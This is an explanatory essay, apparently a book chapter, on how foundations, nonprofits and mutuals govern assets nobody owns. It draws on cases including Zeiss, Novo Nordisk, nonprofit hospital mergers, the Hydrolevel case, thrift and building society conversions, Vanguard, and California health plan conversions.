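Ernst Abbe was a physicist whose theory of the microscope helped make Carl Zeiss's workshop in Jena a leader in optics. He became Zeiss's partner, and in 1889 he set up the Carl Zeiss Foundation, which soon owned the business. Because he didn't expect good intentions to be enough, he wrote a statute in 1896 that limited top managers' pay to ten times that of the average worker. It also gave employees rights to paid holidays, pensions and severance pay, and forbade the company to discriminate by religion or politics.

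These provisions restrain power much more directly than taking away shares does. A foundation director with no stake might still treat workers badly, out of impatience or because she thinks the company needs it, but workers with written rights can go to court. But the provisions protected only the people Abbe had in mind, and the Jena works used forced labor during the Second World War.

A 2004 reform turned Zeiss and its sister company, the glassmaker Schott, into stock companies whose shares the foundation is not allowed to sell. Schröder and Thomsen note that the foundation's proceeds still meet the group's need for capital, pay employees a share of the surplus, and support research and community projects.

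Zeiss now has much more power than it had in Abbe's time. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and Zeiss is its only supplier of mirrors for them, so Zeiss could in principle hold up much of the world's chip production. It hasn't tried to, but foundation ownership may not be the reason. Zeiss depends on ASML nearly as much, because nobody else buys these mirrors, and ASML owns 24.9% of the subsidiary that makes them. Governments also decide whether ASML may sell the machines to China. An ordinary profit-seeking owner would probably act much the same under these conditions.

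### Novo Nordisk: a foundation replaces the board

Novo Nordisk had fewer such constraints when its diabetes and obesity drugs became very popular. In 2024 a US Senate committee questioned its chief executive about the price of its diabetes drug Ozempic, which listed at $969 a month in the United States and cost $59 in Germany. He replied that insurers and middlemen received large rebates on the American price. The German price was low because German health insurers bargain together under government rules, not because a foundation controls Novo Nordisk.

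In the small model of a controller's incentives, someone without a stake has no reason to overcharge customers. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's directors have no personal stake, but the foundation uses the company's dividends to pay for research. Hansmann and Thomsen included a charitable purpose in their index because they expected directors to push harder for profit if they saw it as a means to do good. A director who would be ashamed to overcharge patients for her own benefit may not be ashamed to do it when the money pays for medical research.

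In 2024 the foundation's investment company, Novo Holdings, bought Catalent, an American contractor that fills syringes and injection pens for many drug companies, for $16.5 billion. Novo Holdings then sold three of Catalent's plants to Novo Nordisk for $11 billion. Novo Nordisk badly needed the capacity because patients were struggling to get its obesity drug Wegovy. But its main rival, Eli Lilly, was also a Catalent customer, and Lilly's chief executive raised concerns about relying on a competitor. Regulators let the purchase go through. The deal gave the foundation control of a rival's supplier, although its directors stood to gain nothing personally.

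By 2025 Lilly had overtaken Novo Nordisk in obesity drugs, and Novo Nordisk's shares had lost more than half their value. In May the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would step down, and his successor took over in August. The foundation also pressed for changes to the board. The board proposed adding a few new members and keeping most of the old ones, but the foundation wanted a much larger change at once. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced that they would leave. Shareholders elected a new board in November, with Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair. He already chaired the foundation and had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016.

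This is impressive evidence of effort. Directors with no shares in the company saw it falling behind and acted within months, though they could have collected their fees and waited. The foundation's articles forbid it to give up control, so it couldn't sell and leave the problem to someone else. Scattered shareholders would have struggled to act as quickly. The foundation argued that the old board had been too slow to recognize changes in the American market, and Lilly's lead makes that easy to believe.

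The way the foundation did it is more troubling. Outside investors own 71.9% of the company's shares and so bear most of the losses from any mistake, but they have only 22.7% of the votes and could not have changed the result. The directors who left were independent of the foundation and left because they disagreed with it. Sørensen became chair of the company while also chairing the foundation, which is supposed to judge the company's leaders, and he has his own record as chief executive to defend. Hansmann and Thomsen's study found better results where the foundation's board and the company's board were more separate. Here they became less separate just when the company had to make its hardest decisions.

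Sørensen said he intended to stay for only two or three years. If he then hands over to a chair who is independent of the foundation, the episode will look like an emergency measure. It will look like entrenchment if the foundation's chair still leads the company's board in 2029, even if the shares have recovered by then.

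## Market power in nonprofit hands: hospitals, patents and technical standards

Denmark's foundations are good evidence that directors will work hard for a company they don't own. The third premise also requires that directors use their power for the mission, which is hard to test with Novo Nordisk because there are so few companies to compare it with. American hospitals are easier to study because nonprofit, for-profit and government hospitals treat similar patients, often in the same city, and report a good deal about their finances and services.

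A seller has market power if it can profitably charge more than competition would allow. A hospital has it when patients and their insurers have no alternative nearby. As at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, directors with no financial stake may still want the extra profit. If a nonprofit hospital treats 10,000 privately insured patients a year and charges $500 more for each, it has another $5 million for a free clinic, a new wing or higher salaries. So a director who cares about the poor and one who wants to run a bigger hospital both have a reason to raise prices.

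### The Butterworth case

In 1995 the boards of the two largest hospitals in Grand Rapids, Michigan, voted to merge. Butterworth had 529 beds and Blodgett had 328, while the city's other two general hospitals had about 250 between them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, asked a federal court to stop the merger. McKeague (1996), the judge in *Federal Trade Commission v. Butterworth Health Corp.*, agreed that the merged hospital would have substantial market power, with 47% to 65% of general inpatient care in the area. He still allowed the merger, partly because both hospitals were nonprofits.

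McKeague relied on the work of William Lynk, an economist who testified for the hospitals. Lynk found that nonprofit hospitals with larger market shares tended to charge less in both California and Michigan. The FTC's economist got similar results from the Michigan data but also found higher profit margins in markets with fewer competitors. He suggested that costs might be lower in those markets because many are rural. If so, Lynk's comparison is weak evidence of what happens when two city hospitals stop competing.

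Lynk also theorized that a nonprofit hospital whose board represents its users might act like a consumer cooperative, which gains nothing by overcharging its own members. The two chairmen seemed to represent those users. Richard DeVos had co-founded Amway and David Wagner ran a large bank, so both led companies that bought health care for thousands of local employees. But this is a reason to trust people who have a financial stake, since high hospital prices would have cost their companies money. A board of retired professors would not have had that reason to keep prices down.

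The FTC replied that directors soon become loyal to their hospital, and that both hospitals already earned above-average profits. McKeague thought the profits showed good management, because the hospitals' prices were below average. He called their nonprofit status "material" but not decisive, and also expected the merger to save more than $100 million. He made the hospitals sign a binding promise to freeze their charges for three years and to keep increases within inflation for the next four. A court could hold a for-profit hospital to the same promise, so if prices stayed low in those years, nonprofit control would not be the only reason.

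The merged hospital, which became Spectrum Health, kept growing after the freeze ended. In 2022 it joined with a large hospital system near Detroit to form what is now Corewell Health, which runs more than 20 hospitals.

### Prices after nonprofit mergers

In March 1990 Dominican, a Catholic nonprofit hospital in Santa Cruz, California, bought the city's only other hospital, a for-profit. Within five months it had turned its former competitor into a nursing home and rehabilitation center. The county's only other hospital was Watsonville Community, a local nonprofit 14 miles away. Nobody stopped the deal because it was too small to require advance notice to the FTC.

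Vita and Sacher (2001), in *The Competitive Effects of Not-for-Profit Hospital Mergers*, compared Dominican and Watsonville, the two remaining hospitals, with 16 similar ones elsewhere in California from 1986 to 1996. They measured how much each hospital received per privately insured admission, adjusting for local wages, severity of illness and length of stay. They estimated that the merger raised Dominican's price by $1,005 and Watsonville's by $672, or 23% and 17% of each hospital's average price over the period. Costs per admission barely changed, so better care probably doesn't explain the increases.

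Watsonville's price increase looks especially bad for Lynk's theory, because he expected this kind of community hospital to keep prices down, but it is a less reliable result than Dominican's. An earthquake struck the area in October 1989, five months before the merger. The statistical model attributes a $754 fall in Watsonville's price to the earthquake and a $672 rise to the merger. These nearly cancel out, so the estimate depends heavily on the two quarters of data between the events. Dominican's increase doesn't have this problem, although an estimate that large would turn up about 6% of the time if the merger had no effect.

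Other mergers suggest that Dominican was not unusual. In *Two Hospital Mergers on Chicago's North Shore*, Haas-Wilson and Garmon studied two nonprofit hospital mergers from 2000, using the prices insurers actually paid. Prices rose sharply after one merger but not after the other. Among all American hospitals, mergers between hospitals less than five miles apart raise prices by 6% on average, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Hospital Consolidation Matters* (2024). According to Penn LDI's *Nonprofit Hospitals and Antitrust*, research shows that nonprofits and for-profits raise prices by similar amounts once they gain market power. This is strong evidence that nonprofit status does not restrain prices, though it leaves open whether nonprofits put the money to better use.

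### Following the money in California

In 1990 California began paying hospitals extra for treating the poor. A hospital qualified if at least 25% of its costs came from patients who were uninsured or covered by Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. It received an extra $240 to $1,052 for each day it treated a Medicaid patient. A typical hospital just below that threshold could gain $3 million a year by attracting a few more poor patients.

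Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, studied how 397 California hospitals responded to a program that made extra daily payments for Medicaid patients. Nonprofits and for-profits both sought these patients, and he found no significant difference in how strongly they did so. Government hospitals' share of the state's Medicaid patients fell from 42% before the program to 29% five years later, while their share of uninsured patients, who brought in no extra daily payment, rose from 38% to 48%.

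The state wanted hospitals to treat Medicaid patients, so nonprofits did nothing wrong by competing for them. Their decision to keep the money is more revealing. For every $100 they received, nonprofits' net worth rose by $85 and for-profits' by $100, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group spent significantly more on care or on buildings and equipment, and most of the money went into financial assets. Duggan concluded that the people running nonprofit hospitals were no more altruistic than those running for-profits. A nonprofit board could reply that it was saving for a bad year, which would be hard to disprove with only a few years of data, but a for-profit board could have said the same.

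### Services that lose money

Studies of prices and profits can miss differences in the care hospitals provide. In *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?*, Horwitz (2005) compared more than 30 services using surveys of urban general hospitals from 1988 to 2000. The table gives her estimates of how likely hospitals were to offer three of them, adjusted for size, teaching status, region and the local population.

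| Service | For-profit | Nonprofit | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-heart surgery (profitable), average | 40.9% | 33.6% | 27.9% |
| Emergency psychiatric care (unprofitable), average | 41% | 48% | 56% |
| Home health care, 1988 | 17.5% | 40.9% | 38.1% |
| Home health care, 1996 | 60.9% | 51.7% | 51.9% |
| Home health care, change from 1997 to 2000 | −37.5 points | −7.7 points | −1.5 points |

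Home health care is especially informative because its profitability changed. Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, paid generously for it until Congress cut the payments in 1997. For-profit hospitals quickly added the service while it was profitable and quickly dropped it after the cuts. Nonprofits had offered it more often before the boom, and most of those that offered it kept it afterwards, so their patients were much less likely to lose it.

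The survey has gaps, and for-profit hospitals were less likely to answer it. Nonprofits and for-profits differed clearly in emergency psychiatric care on average, but not when Horwitz tested all the years jointly. Still, the pattern has held up well. Horwitz and Austin Nichols later studied surveys from 2014 to 2019 (Healthcare Economist, 2022). According to Medical Economics, government hospitals were still the most likely to offer unprofitable services, followed by nonprofits and then for-profits.

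Nonprofit hospitals seem to offer unprofitable services only when they can afford to. As for-profits gained more of a local market, nonprofit and government hospitals there also shifted toward profitable services, according to Healthcare Dive's account of the later study. Nonprofit hospitals can therefore reasonably argue that if competition forces them to drop psychiatric care, market power might let them offer more of it.

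*Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits* (Capps, Carlton and David, 2020) tested this argument with detailed data from California and found no evidence that nonprofits were more likely than for-profits to respond to greater market power by giving more charity care or offering more unprofitable services. This is compatible with Horwitz's results, because nonprofits can offer more of these services to begin with and still not add to them when they gain power. A regulator deciding whether to allow a merger should care mostly about how much the hospitals would add after merging.

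Nonprofit hospitals also don't clearly provide more charity care than for-profits, meaning free or discounted treatment for people who can't pay. Ge Bai and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2021 that nonprofits spent $2.30 of every $100 in expenses on charity care, compared with $3.80 at for-profits and $4.10 at government hospitals. Location may explain some of the gap, since for-profits are common in states like Texas and Florida, where many people have no insurance. Still, nonprofits receive large tax breaks partly in return for helping people who can't pay.

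### What a bad year reveals

A hospital's response to a sudden loss can show whether it was holding its prices down. Suppose a for-profit hospital charges $10,000 for an operation because that price earns it the most. If it loses $20 million on the stock market, $10,000 is still its most profitable price, so it has no reason to change it. A nonprofit that could charge $10,000 but charges $9,000 to help its patients can raise its price. If it does so after a loss, it must have been holding the price down before.

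Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody (2017), in *How do nonprofits respond to negative wealth shocks?*, applied this test to the stock market crash of 2008. Among independent nonprofit hospitals, a quarter lost at least 7.9% on their investments that year, while another quarter gained at least 0.5%. The average hospital with a large loss didn't raise its prices, cut the cost of treating patients or give less charity care. It kept its profitable services but dropped unprofitable ones, which in this study meant trauma care, emergency psychiatric care, and drug and alcohol treatment.

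After investment losses, the nonprofits with the most market power, such as famous teaching hospitals, raised their prices and kept their services. So they had probably been charging less than they could, which is better evidence of restraint than anything in the merger studies. But the restraint lasted only until they needed money, and privately insured patients then helped to pay for the losses.

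These results also weaken one of McKeague's arguments in the Butterworth case. The FTC wanted to protect the discounts that insurers had won by making the hospitals compete. McKeague considered these discounts illusory because the hospitals would recover the money from other patients. But in 2008 the average hospital could not recover its losses that way. The hospitals that could do so had a lot of market power, which the merger was going to create.

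Together, Duggan's findings and the service cuts of 2008 reflect poorly on nonprofit hospital boards. A board that saves its windfalls and cuts spending on its mission first does little to restrain anyone. The two studies cover different hospitals almost twenty years apart, so boards may not generally behave this way.

Nonprofit hospitals seem to protect patients' lives better when money is short. *Can Nonprofits Save Lives Under Financial Stress?* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used confidential patient records to study hospitals that suddenly found it harder to borrow. Deaths rose more at for-profits than at nonprofits, where the study found no significant increase. Differences between their patients did not explain the gap. The theory of trust in nonprofits predicts this, because patients can see a hospital's prices more easily than they can see it cutting corners on their care.

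### Unpaid directors and a well-paid chief executive

One reason for the mixed record may be that hospital board members have no financial stake themselves but give the chief executive one. *Control Without Ownership* (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2025) found that the pay of nonprofit hospital chief executives rises with profits, although less than at for-profits, and doesn't depend on the quality of care or the amount of charity care. A chief executive can therefore expect a raise for increasing prices after a merger, but not for keeping a psychiatric ward open at a loss.

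Profit is easier to measure than charity or good care, so boards may reward it without meaning to put it first. Lewellen and colleagues also point out that weak incentives can be sensible when an organization has several goals that are hard to measure. But weak incentives tied only to profit still favor profit over other goals, and it is up to the board to counteract that.

These boards are not well equipped to do so. At hospital systems of similar size, the average nonprofit board has 19.8 members, compared with 9 at for-profits. Independent directors at nonprofits usually serve unpaid and have less experience in health care or finance. The median independent director of a for-profit system earns $270,000 a year and holds $594,000 of its shares.

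Takeovers don't make up for this. Nonprofits with poor finances are only half as likely to be taken over as similar for-profits, and poor care or a lack of charity doesn't change a nonprofit's likelihood of being taken over. Lewellen and colleagues attribute more than half of the overall gap in takeovers to state oversight, since many states require the attorney general to approve a sale. Stricter approval rules also led some struggling hospitals to close.

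### Vitamin D and margarine

A hospital with market power usually raises its prices, but a patent holder can also refuse to sell. In the 1920s Harry Steenbock, a biochemist at the University of Wisconsin, discovered that ultraviolet light could add vitamin D to food. The vitamin prevents rickets, a then-common disease that softens children's bones. Quaker Oats reportedly offered him about $1 million for the rights. He turned it down, and in 1925 alumni set up the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, a nonprofit, to manage the patents and spend the income on research at the university. Steenbock received a share of the royalties, but the trustees did not.

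In many ways the foundation used its power well. It licensed the process to food and drug companies, tested their products to confirm they contained the vitamin, and paid for a lot of research. But it refused to license margarine makers. Wisconsin was a dairy state, margarine was butter's cheaper competitor, and Steenbock had wanted a patent partly to keep his process from them. The children of families who bought margarine because they couldn't afford butter were among those most at risk of rickets.

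An owner who wanted only money would probably have treated these families better, since it would have had little reason to turn away margarine makers who would pay royalties. The trustees gave up income for the university to protect an industry they favored. They could sincerely have called this part of the mission, since the university served Wisconsin and depended on its taxpayers, many of whom were dairy farmers. But the mission didn't include poor families in other states, who had no way to influence the trustees.

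In the mid-1940s, after the foundation had controlled the process for most of two decades, a federal appeals court held the main patents invalid and criticized the foundation for refusing to let the process be used in margarine.

The University of Toronto used a similar power differently. The discoverers of insulin transferred their patent rights to the university in 1923 for a dollar each. The university gave the drug maker Eli Lilly a short head start in the United States, then licensed other manufacturers. Personal gain can't explain the difference, since neither Toronto's governors nor Wisconsin's trustees stood to make money for themselves. But Toronto had no local industry that would suffer if more people got insulin.

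### The Hydrolevel case

Organizations that write technical standards can have market power without owning a patent or selling a product. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a nonprofit, and 46 states had made its boiler safety code law by the time *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) reached the Supreme Court. Manufacturers could hardly sell equipment that did not meet the code. Volunteers from industry wrote and interpreted it because they had the expertise on boilers.

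A boiler can explode if it runs low on water, so manufacturers fit a device that cuts off the fuel. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 a small competitor, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller with a version that included a time delay. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) committee responsible for the part of the boiler code that covered these devices. He helped his company write a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay was acceptable.

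An ASME employee passed the letter to the committee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who had helped draft it. Hardin wrote a reply suggesting that such devices were unsafe, and ASME sent it on its letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product. Hydrolevel never recovered and eventually sold its assets for salvage value.

ASME argued that it should not have to pay because it had gained nothing and had never approved the scheme. The Supreme Court ruled against it six to three. The majority reasoned that the letter had caused harm only because it carried ASME's authority, and that liability would give ASME a reason to supervise its volunteers. The dissenters feared that large damages would hurt nonprofits that do useful work and had no part in the wrongdoing.

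Nobody could make money by owning ASME, but financial interests still influenced its decisions. James's salary came from a company that wanted a particular answer, and ASME let people like him answer in its name. ASME could have required someone with no connection to the companies involved to check the reply before it went out. Such a reviewer could have been hard to find, because most people who know enough about boilers to interpret the code work for companies it affects.

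## Mission drift and conversion: how private stakes return

The argument's fourth premise is that control without ownership will last even when the asset becomes very valuable. ASME and the Wisconsin foundation remained nonprofits after their troubles in court. Many savings institutions and health plans, however, began as organizations that nobody could profit from owning and ended up with private shareholders, often including the managers who had proposed the conversion.

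### Telling drift from change and failure

Mission drift occurs when an organization abandons its purpose without openly deciding to. The March of Dimes was founded to fight polio, and in 1958, when vaccines were defeating the disease in the United States, its leaders announced that it would work on birth defects instead. That change was not drift, because they made it openly. A free clinic that runs out of money hasn't drifted either, because it failed at its purpose without abandoning it. Even a sale to private investors, which a nonprofit tried with the .org internet registry in 2019, is not drift if the board openly decides on it.

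One can test for drift by asking what the organization now does that its founders' stated purpose would not justify, and who decided that it should. The organization has drifted if nobody in particular decided, but has adapted, though perhaps badly, if a board with the proper authority decided in public. The test works poorly when the purpose is vague. Howard Hughes's charter promises to benefit mankind, which would justify almost anything, so one has to rely mostly on who made the decision.

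### The pull of paying customers

In 1929 Baylor University's hospital in Dallas offered local teachers 21 days of hospital care a year for $6. Consumer Reports' *Blue Cross and Blue Shield* (2013) traces how this plan grew into Blue Cross, a network of nonprofit health insurers. The hospital association that approved the plans did not let anyone profit from them beyond fair payment for services. Texas limited the pay of its plan's employees to $6,000 a year each. Nearly all the plans charged every group the same price, whatever its members' age, sex or occupation.

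These rules could not protect the single price from competition. Suppose a plan covers equal numbers of clerks, who cost $60 a year each, and miners, who cost $140. It breaks even by charging everyone $100. A commercial insurer then offers the clerks coverage for $70, and they leave. The plan now loses $40 on every miner, so it must either charge the miners $140 or win back the clerks with a lower price of their own, and in both cases clerks and miners no longer pay the same price.

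The Blue Cross plans did roughly this after commercial insurers entered the market. According to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*, they increasingly competed for the healthiest customers, and eventually only Michigan's plan still served as the insurer of last resort. This fits the definition of drift well, because the founders' purpose did not justify charging sick groups more, and managers made the change gradually to keep their customers. None of the managers needed to profit personally from it. They could also fairly argue that a plan that kept its single price would have collapsed.

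The pressure increases as the market becomes more valuable. Few insurers would have competed for Baylor's first 1,300 teachers, but by 1940 the Blue Cross plans had more than 6 million members.

### Money that only investors can supply

A nonprofit or mutual cannot sell ordinary shares without giving investors a claim on its profits, so it normally has to grow by borrowing or saving its surplus. This can leave it short of money after a bad year. Health Net, a nonprofit health maintenance organization in California, lost $60 million in 1987 and 1988, which used up two-thirds of its cash reserves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Net's Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire*. Its chairman, Roger Greaves, said he did not want to go through that again without investors to turn to.

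Rivals that can sell shares to pay for new clinics or equipment add to the pressure, because a nonprofit has to match them out of its savings or fall behind. When the technology is more valuable, rivals will spend more, and investors will be more eager to offer the nonprofit money in return for a share of its profits and votes. Healthcare Dive reported that nonprofit Blue Cross plans have become more willing to restructure to keep up with for-profit insurers. In 2023 North Carolina's legislature let one of these plans move assets into a parent company run by the same executives.

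But a need for capital doesn't always require conversion. In the 1970s and early 1980s, rising interest rates drained the capital of American savings institutions, known as thrifts, many of which were mutuals whose members were their depositors. *Conversions and Capital of Mutual Thrifts*, by Crofton, Dopico and Wilcox, describes a 1977 proposal by Congress's auditors to let more mutuals count certain bonds as capital. Bondholders would have supplied money without getting votes. The main thrift regulator refused, and then cited the thrifts' lack of capital as a reason to convert.

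### How thrifts behaved with shareholders

Shareholders in a thrift can profit from bets that its depositors would not want. Suppose a thrift has $5 million of capital and makes a bet equally likely to win or lose $20 million. If it wins, the shareholders gain $20 million. If it loses, they lose their $5 million and deposit insurance covers the other $15 million. On average they gain $7.5 million from a bet whose average payoff is zero. At a mutual, the manager cannot take home the $20 million, and she will probably lose her job if the bet fails.

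*Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* (Esty, 1997) found that profits varied more at stock-owned thrifts than at mutuals from 1982 to 1988. Thrifts that converted from mutual to stock ownership also bought riskier assets, and their profits became more variable. Esty's companion paper, *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting*, followed two thrifts that were similar until 1983. One converted and took much bigger risks. It paid significant sums to its controlling shareholders before it eventually failed.

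Shareholders may not have caused all of the difference, because the thrifts that chose to convert may have been the ones that wanted to take risks. Jahera (2006) compared thrifts before and after conversion and found no significant changes. But a similar gap appeared during the financial crisis. In *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025) studied 1,160 small and medium-sized thrifts and found that 2.3% of the mutuals failed between 2007 and 2013, compared with 11.5% of the stock-owned thrifts. Stock-owned thrifts had made more loans to property developers, which were especially risky.

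The gap in failure rates between stock-owned and mutual thrifts narrows among otherwise similar thrifts. In one model, an average thrift had about a 2.5% chance of failing, which would rise to about 4.4% if it were stock-owned. This probably understates the effect of ownership, because the model treats developer loans as a separate cause even though shareholders may have encouraged them. Depositors were safer at mutual thrifts, though perhaps because managers wanted to keep comfortable jobs rather than because they were more public-spirited.

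### The British building societies

British building societies are mutuals that take savings and lend mostly for homes. A 1986 law allowed them to become banks with shareholders, and 10 of the 15 largest did so between 1989 and 2000, taking about 80% of the industry's assets with them. Shiwakoti, Iqbal and Funnell, in *Organizational Form, Business Strategies and the Demise of Demutualized Building Societies*, report that managers initiated every conversion except Bradford & Bingley's. Shiwakoti and other colleagues had earlier found that directors received large pay increases after conversion, and concluded that the prospect of higher pay was one of the main reasons societies converted.

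None of the ten demutualised building societies is still an independent company. Four gave up their independence when they converted, by selling themselves to a bank. Two more, Woolwich and Abbey National, found buyers before the financial crisis. The other four are more troubling because they lost their independence during the crisis. The Building Societies Association's *List of demutualised building societies* records that the government nationalized Northern Rock and the mortgages of Bradford & Bingley in 2008. Santander bought Alliance & Leicester that October, and Lloyds took over the group that included Halifax in January 2009.

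After converting, the societies relied more on money borrowed in financial markets, which can disappear quickly in a panic. Household savings supplied about 75% of their funding before conversion and 69% in the three years after it. Staying mutual did not guarantee safety, though. The Dunfermline, a building society that never converted, collapsed in 2009 after lending on commercial property.

British members had their own reason to approve a conversion, because they usually received free shares or cash. In effect, the members at the time could divide up capital that earlier generations had built. From 1997 the remaining societies made new members sign away any windfall to charity, and no society has converted since 2000. Shiwakoti and colleagues point out that most of the remaining societies are too small to survive alone as banks, so the windfall rule may not be the only reason conversions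 stopped. Still, the rule is an encouraging example for the fourth premise, because it removed a personal stake in ending the arrangement as well as in running it.

### What American insiders gained

American depositors usually got much less because regulators introduced a different method in 1974, which gives members of a converting thrift the first chance to buy shares but no free shares or cash. Crofton and colleagues give the example of a thrift with $6 million of its own capital that sells $6 million of new shares. The buyers' money stays in the thrift, so they pay $6 million and own a business with $12 million of capital. Members who don't buy shares receive nothing, and historically fewer than 5% of members have bought any.

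Share prices rose more on the first day at richer thrifts, though they rarely doubled. In the 1980s, when converting thrifts had capital of about 1.6% of their assets, the average first-day rise was 5.6%. From 1991 to 2004, when mutual thrifts had capital of more than 10%, it was 20.8%. Conversion was therefore most profitable at thrifts with the least need for new capital. Nearly 2,000 mutual thrifts have converted since 1975, and about 500 remained by the early 2010s.

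Credit unions are also member-owned, and a few became thrifts and then sold shares. Wilcox (2007), in *Credit Unions, Conversions, and Capital*, found a median first-day gain of 19% in 17 such sales. The head of one converted institution argued in Credit Union Times' *The real story on stock conversions from a credit union* (2004) that insiders had no better rights than any other depositor, since anyone could buy 25 shares at $10 each. That is true, but a director who invests $200,000 makes $38,000 from a 19% rise, while the buyer of 25 shares makes only $47.50 and so has little reason to read a long prospectus.

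Insiders could also receive shares later as part of their pay. According to American Banker's *From Volunteer CU Directors To Millionaire Stakeholders*, five directors who had overseen the conversion of Pacific Trust, a former credit union in California, each came to hold stock worth $1.4 million to $1.6 million. The chief executive had shares and rights to shares worth $3.9 million. They had bought some of these shares with their own money, and that investment had more than doubled.

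Not every insider who could have profited from a conversion pursued one. An insider at Suncoast, a large Florida credit union, told Credit Union Times that converting could earn him $35 million without risking any of his own money (*Bankers are more excited about potential conversion weakness in credit union industry*, 2006). He was warning against conversions, and Suncoast is still a credit union.

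Members have to approve a conversion, but so few vote that its proposers can succeed with very little support. In 1997 most voters at Citizens Community, a credit union, wanted to convert, but the rules required a majority of all members. The next year Congress reduced this to a majority of votes cast, after lobbying by consultants who specialized in conversions. Citizens Community converted in 2001 with 7% of its members in favor, 4% against and 89% not voting.

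Customers may also get worse terms. Two University of Wisconsin economists found that credit unions paid 1.19% on money market accounts, while those that had converted to banks paid 1.01%, according to Credit Union Times' *Study finds CU to bank conversions hurt members* (2006). The difference is $18 a year on $10,000 of savings, which is too little to make most people attend a meeting.

### Why Vanguard is still mutual

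Vanguard, which manages investment funds, is much richer than any of these institutions. *50 Years of the Vanguard Experiment* (Roth, 2025) puts its assets under management at $10.4 trillion for more than 50 million investors. Those investors own the funds, which in turn own the company.

This structure came out of a fight for control. In 1974 Wellington Management dismissed its chief executive, John Bogle, but he remained chairman of the 11 funds it managed. According to Morningstar's *The index fund turns 50*, the funds' directors set up a company owned by the funds to handle administration, and put Bogle in charge. In taking the job, he gave up the chance to own a fund company.

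A mutual structure alone would not have kept Vanguard mutual. Massachusetts Investors Trust, founded in 1924, was the first mutual fund and had no outside owner. In 1969 its trustees asked investors to approve a switch to an external management company, as Bogle told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in 2004. The investors agreed, and fees soon began to rise, according to Financial Advisor's *Vanguard is more mutual than most mutual funds*.

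Vanguard has probably lasted because the usual pressures are weak or push it toward its purpose. It needs little capital, since its customers bear the losses when markets fall. They come for low fees, which they can easily compare, and most can move their money if the fees rise. In 2017 they paid an average of 0.11% a year, compared with 0.62% at other fund companies, according to Morningstar's *Vanguard Continues to Dominate the Fund Industry* (2018). Keeping its promise of low fees therefore helps Vanguard retain customers, whereas a Blue Cross plan lost healthy customers by keeping its promise.

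Managers could still gain a lot from a conversion. If Vanguard raised its fees by a tenth of a percentage point and nobody left, it would collect another $10.4 billion a year, and shares in a company with that profit would be very valuable. Outsiders also have few ways to check whether managers already benefit. Morningstar noted that Vanguard did not disclose its senior leaders' pay. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that Vanguard had stopped claiming in regulatory filings that it operated "on an at-cost basis". This could be a sign of drift, but tax lawyers had warned that truly providing services at cost might break tax law.

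Mutual ownership has restrained Vanguard's prices more than its reach. By 2018 it held 24% of the American market for such funds, nearly three times its closest rival's share. Its funds are also among the largest shareholders in most big American companies, which gives the people who vote those shares great influence. Vanguard gained this power largely by keeping its promise to investors, since its low fees attracted much of the money it manages.

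### California's health plans

For-profit companies' share of California's HMO market rose from 16% in 1980 to 65% in 1994, partly because nonprofits converted. State law required a converting plan to pay its fair value to a charity. But the plan's managers often wanted to buy it, which gave them a reason to favor a low valuation. The table draws on the Los Angeles Times' *Critics Oppose Health Net's For-Profit Plan* and, for PacifiCare, on an article in The American Prospect by Judith Bell, whose organization, Consumers Union, fought these conversions.

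| Health plan | Converted | Value set at conversion | Later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PacifiCare | 1984 | $360,000 | $45 million within a year |
| Inland | 1985 | $562,000 | $37.5 million when sold in 1986 |
| FHP | 1985 | $38.6 million | $150 million on the stock market in 1986 |
| HEALS | 1987 | $2.1 million | $7.5 million when sold in 1990 |

Some of these increases came from growth or new investment, but growth can hardly explain Inland's. Its accountants first valued it at $165,000, although several doctors who sued said it had annual revenue of $18 million and a net worth of $2.6 million. According to their lawsuit, managers and other investors bought its stock for $15,000, and a year later they sold the company for $37.5 million. At FHP, the managers turned down a $50 million offer from a rival, and a judge ruled that the law did not require competitive bidding. The managers' shares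 were worth $114 million after the company went public.

In 1991, for example, Health Net proposed to convert by paying a new charity $127 million over 15 years and selling the company to 32 of its managers for $1.5 million. Health Net would pay the charity from its future earnings, and the managers would own what the company was worth minus that debt. Outsiders were bidding up to $300 million. At that value, the managers' stake would have been worth $173 million ($300 million − $127 million), or about 115 times what they paid.

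After protests and higher bids, the state demanded that the charity receive $300 million and 80% of the stock. The managers still paid $1.5 million, now for the other 20%. If Health Net was worth exactly $300 million, their shares were worth almost nothing at first. But the *Los Angeles Times* article *Health Net Is Still Enmeshed in Court Battles* (1993) reports that, according to a rival bidder's court papers, the state's own adviser had valued the company at $400 million. That would leave $100 million for the shareholders, including $20 million for the managers, if later payments to the charity are counted as cash. The adviser reportedly put the managers' stake higher, at $28 million.

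The charity's shares had no votes, so the managers got full control of the company with only 20% of its shares. By April 1996 their shares were worth about $315 million, according to Bell, or 210 times what they had paid. If the adviser was right, the shares were already worth about 19 times that price when the managers bought them, and the company's later growth and a rising stock market multiplied their value by another 11.

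Blue Cross of California then tried to avoid paying for a conversion. It moved most of its business into a new for-profit company, WellPoint, and kept 80% of the shares. Blue Cross argued that it had not converted, since the nonprofit still existed. The state approved the plan, and Blue Cross later promised to give charities $5 million a year for 20 years, or $100 million in total. But a new commissioner, Gary Mendoza, reopened the matter in 1993. After a long political fight, the nonprofit's stake went to two new health foundations in 1996. Governing valued the settlement at $3.2 billion.

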